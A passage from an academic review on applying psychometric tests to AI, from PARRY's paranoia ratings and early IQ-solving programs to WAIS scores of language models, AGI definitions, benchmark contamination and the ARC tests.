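The ratings do not show why PARRY seemed paranoid, however, because a failure to understand English could pass for a symptom. When a psychiatrist asked the strong version whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, it replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow from the question, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. In earlier, informal interviews, three clinicians had instead diagnosed brain damage, a diagnosis that Colby and colleagues traced to the program's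 poor handling of language. During the experiment, one of the researchers also corrected misspelled questions before PARRY received them, but did not correct those sent to the patients.

### Could experts recognise the machine?

Colby's colleagues in AI wondered whether experts could tell which of the two patients was the computer program, PARRY. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reported that experts could not. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) reported that 21 of the 41 psychiatrists who replied identified PARRY correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists. Both results are about what guessing would produce.

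Colby and Hilf themselves did not think this proved much. The judges had only read transcripts, and they might have detected the program more easily if they had asked their own questions. More importantly, knowing whether a judge had guessed correctly did not show the researchers how to improve PARRY.

They demonstrated the problem with a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, whatever the interviewer said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of patients, 34 identified the program correctly and 35 did not. The test therefore could not distinguish a theory of paranoia from a random selection of paranoid remarks.

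For this reason, Colby and Hilf preferred ratings on separate dimensions. They wrote to another 400 psychiatrists and asked each to rate the replies of PARRY and a patient on four of twelve dimensions. They received roughly 40 sets of ratings for each dimension:

- PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on anger, mistrust, suspiciousness, bizarreness, thought disorder and failure to understand language.
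- The patients scored significantly higher on delusions.
- There was no significant difference on fear, depression, mania, organic brain syndrome or ideas of reference, which are mistaken beliefs that events or remarks refer to oneself.

PARRY averaged 2.96 for anger, compared with 2.03 for the patients, and 1.51 for delusions, compared with 3.06. The largest gap was on mistrust, where PARRY scored about two points higher. PARRY was therefore noticeably more hostile and less delusional than the real patients, but experts asked to identify the machine did no better than chance.

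The ratings also showed some of the random version's faults. It scored higher than PARRY on thought disorder and bizarreness, but the two did not differ significantly on failure to understand language. Colby and Hilf concluded that PARRY performed significantly better than the random version, but this was true of only two of the three dimensions on which the random version had differed from the patients. The lack of a significant difference in understanding language is a serious weakness in a program whose replies are supposed to depend on what the psychiatrist says.

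### Simulation or assessment?

Most of this work simulated human traits without assessing a machine, but researchers also tested PARRY. Psychiatrists gave it numerical scores for noncognitive characteristics such as anger and mistrust, and the researchers compared these with scores for people. The scores came from observers rather than a questionnaire answered by PARRY, but psychologists also use observer ratings to assess people's personalities.

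The psychiatrists rated PARRY's paranoia, even though Colby's purpose was to check a theory of paranoia rather than to study the program's own character. Similarly, Carpenter and colleagues used their programs to explain human reasoning, but the programs still received scores on Raven's matrices.

A more serious objection is that PARRY may not have had any anger to measure. A program that finds the missing figure in a matrix has solved the problem, whatever its method, but a program can print an angry sentence without being angry. For example, psychiatrists gave high scores for bizarreness even to the random version, whose replies had no connection with what the interviewer had said. The safest interpretation is that the ratings measured how the patient in the transcript came across, which is a noncognitive assessment of the program's behaviour but not evidence of an emotional state behind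 it.

Colby and colleagues similarly distinguished a successful imitation from an explanation. They thought PARRY would become a better explanation of paranoia if it showed a previously unknown feature that researchers then found in patients. Stronger evidence would come from a treatment that worked on the program and then on patients. They acknowledged that they were still some distance from meeting these criteria.

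Later simulations used more psychometric methods. In Read and Miller's Virtual Personalities Model, a neural network represents a person's motives, and different settings produce different simulated people. A factor analysis of their behaviour yields a familiar structure such as the Big Five, five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. This work applies psychometrics to programs, although its purpose is again to explain people.

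If research linking psychometrics and AI is defined broadly, the 1962 conference is a substantial exception to Pellert's claim. The clearest case of assessment, however, is PARRY, a single program that psychiatrists rated on scales that were not an established psychological test. This is too little evidence to refute the word "mainly" in Pellert's claim, because researchers tried far more programs on intelligence-test problems. Still, researchers were measuring the apparent personality of a computer program by 1971, about fifty years before they began giving personality inventories to language models.

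## The dispute over intelligence tests as a measure of machines

Evans, Carpenter and Colby used their programs mostly to solve a hard problem or to explain people. Some researchers wanted to use psychological tests more ambitiously, as a goal for AI and a measure of its progress. Others replied that a test that works well on people may reveal very little about a machine. They argued about this mainly between 2003 and 2015, before language models came into wide use, and nearly all of them meant tests of ability.

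### Newell's single program

Newell (1973) made his suggestion while commenting on the papers at a psychology symposium. He proposed three ways to make such experiments build on one another. These were building complete models of how people process information, studying one complex task such as chess in full, or keeping the small laboratory tasks and writing a single program that takes the instructions for each task and performs them all. An intelligence test such as the WAIS, the Wechsler scale for adults, would serve the same purpose because it contains many kinds of problem.

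Newell meant this as a way to fix psychology. He thought AI was doing better, since its researchers kept producing programs that did everything earlier ones did and more. Bringsjord's *Psychometric artificial intelligence* nevertheless presents the passage as describing a neglected route to machine intelligence. Bringsjord reasons that because Newell saw people as information processors, he considered understanding human intelligence and building it to be one project. But in the same passage, Newell described AI as related to the psychology of thought "though still distinct". The idea that AI needs intelligence tests to guide it therefore comes more from Bringsjord than from Newell.

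### Psychometric AI and the robot PERI

Bringsjord and Schimanski began by asking what the "I" in AI stands for. They argued that psychometricians already had a working answer, that an agent is intelligent if and only if it does very well on every accepted intelligence test. They considered this too narrow, so their definition of Psychometric AI requires "at least solid performance" on every validated test of mental ability. Besides IQ tests, they included "tests of artistic and literary creativity, mechanical ability, and so on". In one of their examples, a creativity test, the test taker lists as many unusual uses for a tin can as they can.

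Their robot, PERI, had a mechanical arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera, a microphone and a speaker. It could do Block Design, a part of the WAIS in which the test taker arranges coloured blocks to match a picture. PERI's program recorded what was on each side of each block, then divided the target picture into more and more parts until every part matched a side of an available block. It found the solution in less than a second, and the arm put the blocks in place. For legal reasons Bringsjord and Schimanski could not print the WAIS problems, so they demonstrated PERI on a commercial puzzle with four cubes, in which all touching edges must have the same colour. PERI solved the hardest arrangement in seconds, while a clever person might need half an hour.

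Bringsjord and Schimanski also replied to several objections. Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein had written in 1987 that a machine's good IQ score would not be convincing, because programmers would have to prepare the machine for each kind of question and could not simply explain the task to it in conversation. Bringsjord and Schimanski accepted this for narrow tests such as Evans's geometric analogies, but not for the WAIS. In its Comprehension section, an examiner asks questions in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber instead of plastic. A machine that could answer such questions would plainly understand some language.

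Another objection was that the Turing test already covers everything Psychometric AI might test. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Bringsjord and Schimanski answered that passing it was too distant a goal to guide anyone's work. At a conference in 2000 marking Turing's prediction that a machine would pass by the end of the century, no system conversed better than a toddler. Separate tests divide the problem into parts, many of which are within reach.

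Bringsjord and Schimanski answered the complaint that Block Design was too simple to support such large claims by saying that PERI was the beginning of a research programme, and that AI's pioneers had made large claims on less evidence. This reply is weak because the pioneers' claims often turned out to be wrong. PERI's method worked for any puzzle of the same general type, but it was still limited to block puzzles. Bringsjord and Schimanski's answer to Fischler and Firschein depends on the Comprehension section, which PERI had not passed.

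### Did Psychometric AI include personality tests?

In their survey of about thirty test-solving programs, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted to include tests "about personality". If they are right, Pellert's history omits an early proposal for noncognitive assessment in one of the works it cites.

The original paper does not support this. Its definition covers tests of mental ability, and its examples are tests of reasoning, general knowledge, creativity and manual construction. "And so on" could extend to other abilities, but hardly to extraversion, because a "solid performance" requires a test with better and worse answers. The paper comes closest to noncognitive attributes when it discusses whether a machine could feel grief or pleasure. Bringsjord and Schimanski treat this as a question about consciousness and side with Turing, who thought that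 the right outward behaviour would justify ascribing such states. They propose no measure of temperament or values.

Bringsjord's 2011 article gives almost the same definition, and the studies it introduces concern mechanical comprehension, arranging pictures to tell a story, verbal analogies and children's abilities. The survey's remark seems to be a mistake, perhaps made because psychometrics as a whole does include personality.

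### An average score from 960 lines of code

In the same year, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program of about 960 lines of Perl. The program recognised the type of a question from keywords, such as "next" and "sequence", and applied a rule for that type. It could handle three of the nine common forms of question that Sanghi and Dowe listed: continuing a series of numbers, continuing a series of letters, and finding letters that complete one word and begin another. For a question of the last form, such as "wi..nt", it searched a word list for letters that fit both words, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent".

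If the program could not deal with a question that offered n possible answers, it received 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing. Sanghi and Dowe also retyped most of the questions in a format that it could read. It took twelve tests:

| Test | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 |
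| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The program averaged 96.27 across the twelve tests, close to the human average of about 100. This was mostly because of its scores on Eysenck's eight tests, where it averaged 105.5. On the other four, all from websites, it averaged 77.8. Sanghi and Dowe explain that it did well on tests of calculation and pattern-finding and badly on tests of general knowledge and language. They had themselves written that a program should not depend too much on the particular test.

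In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe asked whether a program that outscored a person on an IQ test would be more intelligent than that person, and left the question open. They explained their program's success by arguing that giving an IQ test takes little intelligence, because the examiner only reads out a list of questions with known answers. A judge in Turing's test can choose each question in light of the previous reply, which makes the test much harder to prepare for.

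Dowe and Hernández-Orallo drew a stronger conclusion in 2012, writing that the purpose had been to show that conventional IQ tests are not for machines. The program was an undergraduate project that had taken a quarter of a semester, and nobody would call it intelligent. If it could still get an average score, that score is not enough to show average intelligence.

That argument counts against accepting the score by itself. It is a much weaker objection to Psychometric AI, which requires solid performance on every validated test. A program that scores 59 on one test and cannot read a picture question falls far short of this standard. However, the program showed how little effort a programmer needs to earn some of the marks, which makes it harder to treat a rising score as progress.

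### Detterman's challenge to Watson

IBM's computer Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. In response, Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered on behalf of researchers who study human intelligence to put together a unique set of tests for any computer whose makers accepted. The result would be an actual IQ score. The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could give the computer data and then write procedures for organising them. At the second, they had to supply all the procedures before the data, and the computer had to organise the information itself, as people do. Only a computer that passed the second level would count as truly intelligent, and Detterman doubted that anyone would try soon.

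Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with him that intelligence tests were better than quiz shows or chess, but pointed out that Sanghi's program had already made some progress on such tests. The program probably belonged at the first level, since its developers knew the usual types of question, but it had passed tests it had not seen before.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had no doubt that Detterman's colleagues could devise tests that average people would pass and the Perl program would fail. Someone would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to find new tests. The two researchers compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Reading such letters separates people from the machines of the day but is not a sign of intelligence. Tests chosen because machines fail them measure how machines currently differ from people, and examiners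 will have to replace those tests as machines improve.

Whether this objection holds depends on how the examiners choose the tests. They could fix the tests in advance, for reasons drawn from research on people, and keep them however the machines performed. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) asks what those reasons would be, and whether the examiners would resist changing the tests once a machine had passed. Detterman's second level does address the Perl program's main advantage, its built-in rules for familiar question types. But that level would be hard to enforce, because the designers of any learning program make some choices about what it looks for.

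### Do the correlations carry over to machines?

An IQ test takes an hour or two and contains a few kinds of puzzle, none of which matters much in itself. Psychologists use the result to draw conclusions about a person's reasoning in general. They rely, as with Raven's matrices, on the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Charles Spearman attributed these correlations to a general factor, *g*, and argued that any test is a suitable measure of intelligence if it correlates with *g*. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that narrow abilities may not reflect broad ones outside the human population.

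Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give two reasons to expect problems in using human intelligence tests on machines. One is that a test's correlation with *g* in humans does not predict how hard the test is for machines. Arithmetic has a fairly low correlation with *g*, and computers are good at it. Completing a series has a high correlation, and even the Perl program was good at that. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low correlation, and machines at the time were bad at it. If a high correlation with *g* made a test hard for machines too, series completion should have been among the last tests they did well on.

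Their other reason is that a correlation needs a population, and there is no natural population of machines. Suppose three programs take tests of letter series, analogies and matrices, and each program scores 30 on a different test and 0 on the other two. The correlation between any two of the tests is −0.5, so a good result on one predicts a poor result on the others. Now suppose a single general program takes all three tests under three time limits, scoring 10 on every test under the first limit, 20 under the second and 30 under the third. The correlation is now 1, although only the choice of test takers has changed.

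The same problem affects item difficulty and norms, which also depend on a population. A programmer can write a program that fails the items people find easy and solves the ones they find hard. Besold and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to have an IQ of 20 or 524, on a scale where people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. They also doubt that relationships found in people, such as the one between intelligence and reaction speed, would hold for computers.

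Both reasons count against applying human correlations to machines, but machines may still have correlations of their own. A researcher could define a population for a particular purpose, such as all the systems that a company could buy this year, give them many tests and calculate the correlations. The conclusions would apply only to systems like those and might soon be out of date, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn. The study would then need to be repeated, but it would still be worth doing. In 2012 there was little to study because few programs could take more than one kind of test.

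Besold (2014), in *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, thinks the argument also applies to psychometric AI, even though a system that passes every test has no need of correlations between them. He argues that intelligence tests measure performances that go along with what we regard as intelligence in people, and so measure intelligence only indirectly. A machine with top marks on every test might resemble a person with savant syndrome, who has exceptional skills in some areas without the general ability we would normally infer from them. Any set of tests, however large, might also miss some aspect of intelligence.

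Besold does see an advantage in psychometric tests, because their numerical scores let researchers compare two systems or follow one system over time, which neither Turing's test nor a vague goal like "human-level intelligence" allows. He also expects that a truly intelligent machine would eventually have to do well on such tests. In his view, they can show what a system still lacks, but passing all of them would not settle whether it is intelligent.

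Preparation can help a machine pass an intelligence test, but an intelligent machine can also fail one because of the way the examiner gives it. *On the universality of cognitive tests* uses the example of Stephen Hawking, who could no longer speak and produced words slowly with the help of equipment. He would have struggled with a conventional intelligence test because of how he had to give his answers. A machine might likewise fail because it cannot follow English instructions or hold a pencil.

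### Grading a series without a population: the C-test

If no population can be used to measure how hard an item is for machines, its difficulty has to be worked out from the item itself. Kotovsky and Simon had already compared the errors people made on letter series with the length of each series' description. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo, at first with Minaya-Collado, used a more general notion of description to create the C-test.

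The starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A series such as a, b, a, b, a, b has a short program however long it goes on, while a random series has none much shorter than the series itself. Unfortunately, no procedure can work out this length for every object, because a short program that is still running might or might not produce the object eventually. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a version that also counts running time. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, explain its terms, and it can be written as:

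$$Kt_U(x) = \min_{p:\,U(p)=x} \left\{ l(p) + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(U,p,x) \right\}$$

Here $x$ is the series, $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, and $p$ is any program that makes $U$ produce $x$, written $U(p)=x$. The length of $p$ in bits is $l(p)$, and $\mathrm{time}(U,p,x)$ is the number of steps $U$ takes to produce $x$ from $p$. The symbol $\min$ means that we take the program with the smallest total.

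Suppose one program for a series is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps. Since $\log_2 1024 = 10$, its total is 20 + 10 = 30. Another is 26 bits long but takes only 4 steps, for a total of 26 + 2 = 28. If no other program has a lower total, the complexity of the series is 28. Because running time counts toward the total, a search can abandon any program once it has run long enough to exceed the best total so far, which makes the value computable in principle.

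On the C-test's scale, the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9. It moves three letters at a time, so the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between one sequence that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and another that skips every second letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. The items ranged in complexity from 7 to 14, because those below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard even for the test's designers. In what Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call an amateur experiment, people took the C-test together with some IQ tests, and the results correlated strongly.

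The most damaging objection was based on the Perl program, which solved some of the high-complexity series and could score slightly better than people overall. Defining difficulty mathematically had not made the test any harder to prepare for than an ordinary one.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reply that this does not affect the link between such exercises and the theory of inductive inference, which concerns how to find general rules in particular data. Their reply is partly convincing, because complexity describes how much a solver has to find if it starts with only the basic operations of $U$, whereas the Perl program started with ready-made routines for common types of series. Its success therefore does not show that the difficulty grades are wrong, but it does show that an examiner who knows nothing about how a machine was prepared cannot infer its ability from the grades of the items it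 solves. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept this when they include the C-test among the tests that rely on too many assumptions about the test taker.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

A C-test item is over once the test taker has answered. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted to include action as well. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts, picked out what these had in common, and turned it into an equation for arbitrary machines. Roughly, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it performs well in a wide range of environments:

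$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence. $E$ is the set of environments, all of which a computer could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them. An environment, such as a maze or a game, gives the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale limited to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. $\sum$ means that we add up the results over all environments.

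The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives more weight to simple environments, since each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. For example, two environments with complexities of 3 and 10 have weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.113, while an agent with 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores only about 0.063. Good performance in simple environments therefore counts far more than excellent performance in complex ones. The measure needs no human norm group and does not depend on how the agent works inside.

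An obvious objection is that nobody can calculate this measure, because $K$ is uncomputable and the sum runs over infinitely many environments. The usual reply is that a definition can be useful even if we can only approximate it. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mention efforts to do so, such as using Levin's complexity to guide a practical search and building a working approximation of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that adapts as well as any general-purpose agent could. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" test that samples environments of known complexity and adjusts them to the agent's performance. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and get a rough score, which is more accurate the longer the test runs.

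Approximation makes the measure usable but brings back some of the earlier problems, because the examiner has to choose a finite sample of environments and a program may do well on it for uninteresting reasons. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that in preliminary trials, some simple algorithms written in advance scored better than people on a varied set of randomly generated tasks. The result was uncomfortably similar to Sanghi's, even though the tasks were new to the algorithms and did not come from a human test.

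Researchers have continued this approach with much more capable systems. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues test leading AI models on problems derived from the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference, which they present as an alternative to human-centred questions. Psychologists have also continued to argue their side, and *Defining Intelligence* concludes that the evidence better supports speaking of artificial achievement and expertise than of artificial intelligence. That distinction would fit a program that scores highly on material it has practised.

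### Universal psychometrics

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to keep most of psychometrics and change the parts that depend on a human population. They called for universal tests, which would be valid for people, other animals, machines, and combinations or groups of these, at any level of ability. Universal psychometrics, the discipline that would develop these tests, would use the idea of difficulty from the theory of computation, adaptive testing and factor analysis from psychometrics, and rewards instead of verbal instructions, as in research on animals.

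Universal tests are meant for cases where the examiner knows nothing about the test taker, perhaps not even whether it is a machine. They were not meant to replace IQ tests for people, because a specialised test is quicker and more precise when the examiner knows what kind of test taker it is for. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected universal tests to take several decades to develop.

AI researchers usually evaluate a system on the task it was designed for, such as driving or translation, which makes sense for a specialised system. For a general system, Hernández-Orallo recommends in *AI Evaluation* measuring abilities, including the ability to learn tasks it has never faced. Universal psychometrics would provide the common framework for measuring them.

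The framework covers a far wider range of test takers than Psychometric AI, but not a wider range of attributes. It is defined in terms of cognitive abilities and leaves out personality, values and attitudes. This is good evidence for Pellert's claim, because even the researchers with the most ambitious plans for testing machines intended to test only what machines could do.

The mathematics may be part of the reason. In Legg and Hutter's equation, the environment determines the rewards and the agent's score depends on how much reward it collects, so the examiner decides in advance what counts as success. That is reasonable in a measure of ability, but it leaves no room for the agent's own preferences. An agent that passed up the rewards because it preferred something else would score as low as one that could not earn them.

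## Ability tests given to language models, and the statistics behind them

A language model takes a test much as the single program Newell imagined would, by reading the instructions for each task and trying to follow them. An examiner can switch the test from defining words to completing letter series by typing a different question, without a separate routine for each task.

This weakens the "big switch" objection. It also creates a new problem, because a model's training text may include the test. And it gives researchers a large group of machines that can all take the same tests, which they lacked in 2012. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) notes that until then there had been too few capable language models to study how their scores on different tests correlate.

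### The Wechsler scale given to ten models

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave the fourth edition of the Wechsler scale, the WAIS, to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They turned the questions into prompts that included the manual's own instructions and examples, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers. The models took subtests from three of the scale's four parts:

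- **Verbal comprehension:** saying how two things are alike, defining words, answering general-knowledge questions and reasoning about everyday situations.
- **Working memory:** repeating and reordering strings of digits, solving arithmetic problems, and sorting mixed letters and numbers.
- **Perceptual reasoning:** completing visual patterns, choosing the pieces that make up a picture, balancing drawings of scales and finding what is missing from an image. Only the six models that accept images took this part.

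The researchers left out Block Design, which the robot PERI could do, because a language model cannot move real blocks. They also left out the fourth part, processing speed, because they saw no way to test it that would allow a valid comparison with people. None of the models received a full-scale IQ, because that requires a processing speed score.

Scores on each part are on the same scale as IQ, where people average 100:

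| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Goldfish | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini Nano (text only) | 89 | 95 | not taken |

Most models thus scored higher than nearly everyone in the norm group on two parts and lower than nearly everyone on the third. Because the models have no age, the researchers had to choose an age group to compare them with, and chose people aged 25 to 29.

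The human norms are a more serious problem at the top of the scale. The longest string in the digit test has nine digits, so a model that could repeat 900 would score no higher than one that could repeat nine. All ten models could repeat nine, as can 17.5% of people in that age group.

The digit test is also a doubtful measure of memory in a model. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, while a model can still read them in the text as it writes the answer, an advantage that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge for some of the tests. The model's task is therefore closer to copying from a page. The percentile correctly describes where the model's answers would fall among people's answers, but it does not show that the model has an exceptional working memory. The format could also lower a score, because the researchers kept phrases such as "Listen", and some models answered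 that they were listening or that a text-based assistant could not hear.

Combining subtests can also hide large differences between them. Psychologists add scores on word knowledge and verbal reasoning because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on devices, got the highest possible score of 19 for general knowledge but only 1 for saying how two things are alike. Its combined verbal score of 89, a little below average, hides both results. Nano could also repeat nine digits forwards but only three backwards, a gap that about 1% of people show.

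### Harder questions, and models as the norm group

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) again presents the WAIS scores of the same six image-reading models, so this part is not a replication. The perceptual scores of Claude 3 Opus and one Gemini model appear to have been swapped. The new part is the AIQ Benchmark, which has nine subtests and 428 newly made questions. Some questions go far beyond human limits, such as those with number strings of up to 1,600 items.

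Two subtests use balance scales to test the same mathematics, one describing the scales in words and the other showing them in pictures. In an easy question, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the model has to work out that one triangle balances one cross. Harder questions use up to four scales. If a model does better on the worded version, the difference probably comes from reading the pictures rather than from the algebra.

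These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models tested, from oldest to newest:

| Subtest | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales described in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Scales shown in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding the missing part of an image | 53 | 63 | 80 |
| Reversing strings of digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |

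Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture favours language and that scaling alone may not correct this. The results for 2.5 Pro fit this conclusion, but those for 3.1 Pro do not fit it well, because it solved 38 of the 39 scale problems in both versions. Pictures were harder for several generations of models, but the gap on this task then closed. Finding the missing part of an image remains a weakness, though the newest model did much better at it than the first.

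The benchmark also shows how hard it is to keep tests difficult for new models. Scores on all four working-memory subtests had reached 100% by 3.0 Flash, the second-newest model. The vocabulary test used rare words to make its questions harder. This works reasonably well for people, who seldom see such words, but the models, trained on enormous amounts of text, did about equally well on rare and common words.

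The researchers accept that the benchmark will need new questions from time to time. They set its scale by the performance of models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference, instead of a human norm group. This avoids the WAIS's human ceiling, but a score no longer shows how a model compares with people.

### Defining general AI by a list of human abilities

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that is about as capable as people across the whole range of mental tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make AGI measurable with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities, based on a century of research on how test scores correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

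Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and defined AGI as a score of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%:

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
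| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Neither model could store what it learned in one conversation and use it days later. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context windows, which let a model read a lot of text at once, partly hide this weakness. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its worst parts.

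The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 earned 29 of 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of 70 for the other abilities. If those first three counted for half of the total, its score would be about 68% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one choice among many and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so two graders could give the same model different scores. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and much stronger models have followed.

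A taxonomy of human abilities also rests on assumptions about humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the decisions about how to adapt the tests and weigh the results, which AI researchers made. Evidence for the theory does not automatically support those decisions. It also does not establish whether an adapted question measures the same property in a machine as in a person, as the digit test illustrates.

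Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made a similar proposal with stricter rules for testing in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience, including attention, learning and social cognition. They want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education to take the same tests as the AI system, under the same conditions. The system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. So far this is a plan, illustrated with made-up profiles, and they think several faculties still lack good tests.

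They also discuss propensities, such as a system's tendency to take risks, and call them critical for deciding whether to deploy it. But their taxonomy covers only abilities, so one of the most ambitious recent plans for human-based testing of AI would still not test propensities.

### Questions a model may have seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model that can normally solve half of the problems on a 100-problem test had 30 of them, with their answers, in its training data. It recalls those 30 answers and solves 35 of the other 70 problems, so it scores 65 instead of 50.

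Repeating the test would not reveal that a model had memorized the answers, because the model would recall the same ones each time. The test would still be reliable, since its scores would be consistent, but it would be less valid as a measure of ability.

Outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models that took the WAIS, so they could not have known whether its questions were in there. The remedies therefore change the questions or hide them:

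- **Rewording.** Hendrycks and colleagues, who complain that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on similar questions, suggest rephrasing each question or asking a similar but distinct one. Ye and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which models' apparent success at reasoning collapsed after such changes.
- **New questions.** A computer can generate questions that did not exist when the model was trained, as with the AIQ Benchmark, although the model may still have practised thousands of questions of the same type.
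- **Private questions.** Burnell and colleagues recommend test sets that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen, with an independent party to check both the questions and the results.

A lower score after rewording does not prove contamination, because the new version may be harder. The safest check is to give both versions to people too. If the rewording lowers the model's score by 30 points and people's by 2, the model's original score was probably misleading, either because the model had seen the questions or because it relied on some detail of their wording.

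Private test questions become less private the more often examiners use them, because testing a model that runs on a company's computers requires sending the questions to that company. Examiners eventually need to replace the questions.

### Chollet's argument and the ARC tests

Beyond the problem of leaked questions, François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task tells us about a person's intelligence only because of how people acquire skills. A strong chess player must have learned the game, and the ability to learn it would have helped with many other things. A machine's skill may instead come from its programmers or from an enormous number of practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like without making it better at anything new.

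He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. He kept the psychometric practice of measuring broad abilities with varied tasks that the test taker has not seen, and the requirement that tests be reliable and valid. He dropped questions about vocabulary and general knowledge because they test what a system has already learned. He also wanted the tasks to be new to the system's developers, a condition that doesn't apply to human testing.

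The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to find the rule and apply it to another grid. The format resembles Raven's matrices, but the rules vary much more. The tasks should require only basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects and counting.

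According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. All the tasks are therefore solvable without special training, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%, because a task that two people solved and eight failed would still be kept.

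Models have caught up with people on the first version. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, about the same as the two people scored.

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describe the games as new, turn-based environments in which an agent has to explore and work out the goal. People can complete all of them. According to The Decoder, a system's score on each level depends on how it compares with a human player, later levels count for more, and playing faster than the human earns no bonus.

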